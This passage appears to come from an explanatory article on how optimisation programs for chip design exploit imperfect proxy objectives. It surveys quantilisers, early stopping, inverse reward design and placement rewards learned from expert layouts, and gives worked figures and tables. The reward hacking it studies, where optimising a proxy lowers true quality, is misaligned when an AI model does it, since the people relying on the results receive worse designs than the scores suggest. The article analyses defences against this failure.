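D is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the program has changed the probabilities of the designs. The last term is the most harm that the proxy's errors can do for that value of D. If the program chooses at random from the top fraction q of designs, D is √(1/q − 1).

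With a correlation of 0.9, choosing from the top 10 per cent gives a proxy gain of 1.75 and a D of 3, so true quality improves by at least 0.27. For the top 1 per cent, the proxy gain is 2.67 but D is nearly 10, and true quality could fall by as much as 1.9. If the errors were normally distributed, true quality would improve by 1.6 and 2.4 respectively, so the guaranteed results are far below the likely ones. With a correlation of 0.59, as estimated between AlphaChip's proxy cost and wire length, the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement, even for the top half.

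Keeping a program close to human designs also rules out real discoveries. Such a program would not have found the best of PrefixRL's adders, which were unlike any that people had designed.

**Early stopping.** *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from geometry. It represents a policy as a point that records how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy gets more reward the further it lies in that direction. Training on a proxy reward moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches the boundary of what is possible, where it has to turn and follow that boundary.

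Suppose the designer knows only that the true reward's direction is within 30 degrees of the proxy's. A step 50 degrees from the proxy's direction is then at most 80 degrees from the true direction, so it still improves the true reward. A step 70 degrees from the proxy's direction could be 100 degrees from the true direction and reduce the true reward. The safe rule is to stop when the next step would be more than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction.

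To measure how often this problem occurs, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They paired random true rewards with proxies at various distances from them, then optimised for each proxy more strongly in stages. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average.

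The rule needs a limit on how wrong the proxy can be. If the designer sets the limit too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, training stops almost at once. PPAPlace's timing predictions became misleading after about 22 macro movements, but Chen and Han could see this only by routing the layouts. A team that can run such checks can stop when the measured result gets worse, without estimating that limit.

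### Treating the objective as evidence

Engineers write an objective with certain designs in mind. It may be a good guide among those designs and say little about others. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) turns this observation into a method. As Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, describe it, the program observes the objective that a designer chose and infers a probability distribution over what the designer really wants. It assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the cases they considered:

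probability of writing an objective ∝ exp(β × true value of the design it selects in those cases)

A larger β represents a more careful designer.

Suppose a processor scores 10 for throughput with a debug port and 11 without one. There is a 50% chance that the designer values the port at 3 points, but the objective they wrote counts only throughput. The only alternative was an objective that also added 3 points for the port.

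If every design that the designer considered had a port, the same design would have scored best under both objectives. The designer's choice of objective is then no evidence about whether the port matters, and the probability that it does stays at 50 per cent. The expected value is 11.5 with the port and 11 without it, so the program should keep the port, even though removing it would score better on the stated objective.

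If the designer had also considered designs without a port, leaving the port out of the objective would be evidence that they didn't value it. With β at 1, a designer who valued the port would write the throughput-only objective 12 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for one who didn't. The probability that the port matters falls to 14 per cent, so the program should remove the port.

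The program can only be uncertain about features that someone has included in its list of possible aims. If the list doesn't include debug ports, the program will remove them without accounting for their possible value. The calculation also takes a lot of computing, because the program has to work out which design each possible objective would have selected, and for a chip each answer could require a full search.

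Mindermann and colleagues have the designer pick the best of several reward functions. The program selects each comparison that is expected to reveal the most about the designer's true aim. In their test environments, this worked substantially better than inferring the aim from one stated objective. But each comparison takes the designer's time, and designers may judge abstract formulas less reliably than finished designs.

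### Learning the objective from expert layouts

Experts' finished layouts are another source of evidence. Placement experts consider dataflow, regularity and awkward gaps between macros, which are hard to express in a formula. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, therefore learned a reward for macro placement from such layouts.

A finished layout doesn't show how the expert arrived at it, so the team assumed an order and treated the layout as a series of moves that each place one macro. They trained two kinds of reward model:

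- **EIM-P** compares the expert's position for a macro with a random legal position, and learns to give the expert's the higher reward.
- **EIM-D** uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that makes the expert's whole series of moves score better than the alternatives.

Each model learned from 50 expert-assisted layouts of a single circuit. The team then measured how often it gave the expert's move a higher reward than a sample of random ones:

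| Circuit | Random guessing | Wire length | EIM-D | EIM-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane133 (used in training) | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Superblue1 (used in training) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Ariane136 (similar to Ariane133) | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Superblue18 (unlike Superblue1) | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

EIM-P imitated the experts almost perfectly on familiar circuits but did no better than chance on Superblue18. A team that had tested it only on the two Ariane circuits would have missed this failure.

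The team then trained a placer with each reward. On Ariane133, total negative slack after detailed routing was −3,067 nanoseconds with EIM-D and −3,147 with EIM-P, compared with −2,767 for the expert. MaskPlace, the same kind of placer with a wire-length reward, scored −3,760 even though its wires were the shortest of the four. On seven unseen Superblue circuits, EIM-D had the best average rank of five methods for total negative slack and congestion, but it ranked only third for worst negative slack. A placer trained with a learned reward can therefore still do less well on the slowest path.

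#### Do the models copy the experts' blind spots?

EIM-P's training data label every expert move as better than a random alternative, even if the random position would have made a faster chip. Most random positions are poor, so the labels are probably right most of the time. But the model learns to distinguish expert moves from random ones, which is easier than distinguishing an excellent move from a good one.

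The effect of the experts' blind spots on the model depends on their kind. If different experts make different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel out in training. If all the experts share a habit, such as putting macros at the edge of the chip, the model rewards the habit whether or not it helps a particular circuit. If the experts ignored a quality such as ageing, their layouts contain no deliberate choices about it, so training on them doesn't push the model to protect it.

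A placer trained on a reward copied from experts can still outperform them, because it can find arrangements they never tried. On Superblue1, the EIM-P placer's worst negative slack was −59 nanoseconds, better than the expert's −67, although its total negative slack was worse. To test whether the models copy the experts' blind spots, a team could add a known mistake to all the training layouts and see whether the trained placer repeats it.

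### Which remedy suits which failure?

| Failure | What can help | What can't |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit gives wrong outputs for untested inputs | Equivalence checking | A second synthesis tool |
| A timing tool reports zero delay | A second timing tool, or a quantiliser if the fault is rare | Equivalence checking |
| A surrogate overrates unfamiliar layouts | Conservative training, early stopping, staying near trusted designs | More functional tests |
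| The objective omits a debug port | Staying near designs that have one, inverse reward design, equivalence checking if the port is among the outputs compared | A more accurate measurement of speed and area |
| The best of many noisy runs was lucky | Running the winner again with new random seeds | Equivalence checking |

Quantilisers and reference policies are attractive because they don't require anyone to identify the failure in advance, but they also limit improvement when the objective is sound. The gate, the conservative surrogate and the learned placement reward all have results on hardware design tasks. The evidence for early stopping comes from small artificial environments where a program can compute the optimal policy exactly, which nobody can do for a chip.

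One remedy can also reduce how much quality another sacrifices. Suppose a check catches nine in ten of the faulty designs in the quantiliser example, so that only one design in 10,000 still triggers the fault. The team can reduce q from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent without increasing the 10 per cent risk of picking a faulty design, and the expected true quality rises from about 2.2 to 2.8 standard deviations.
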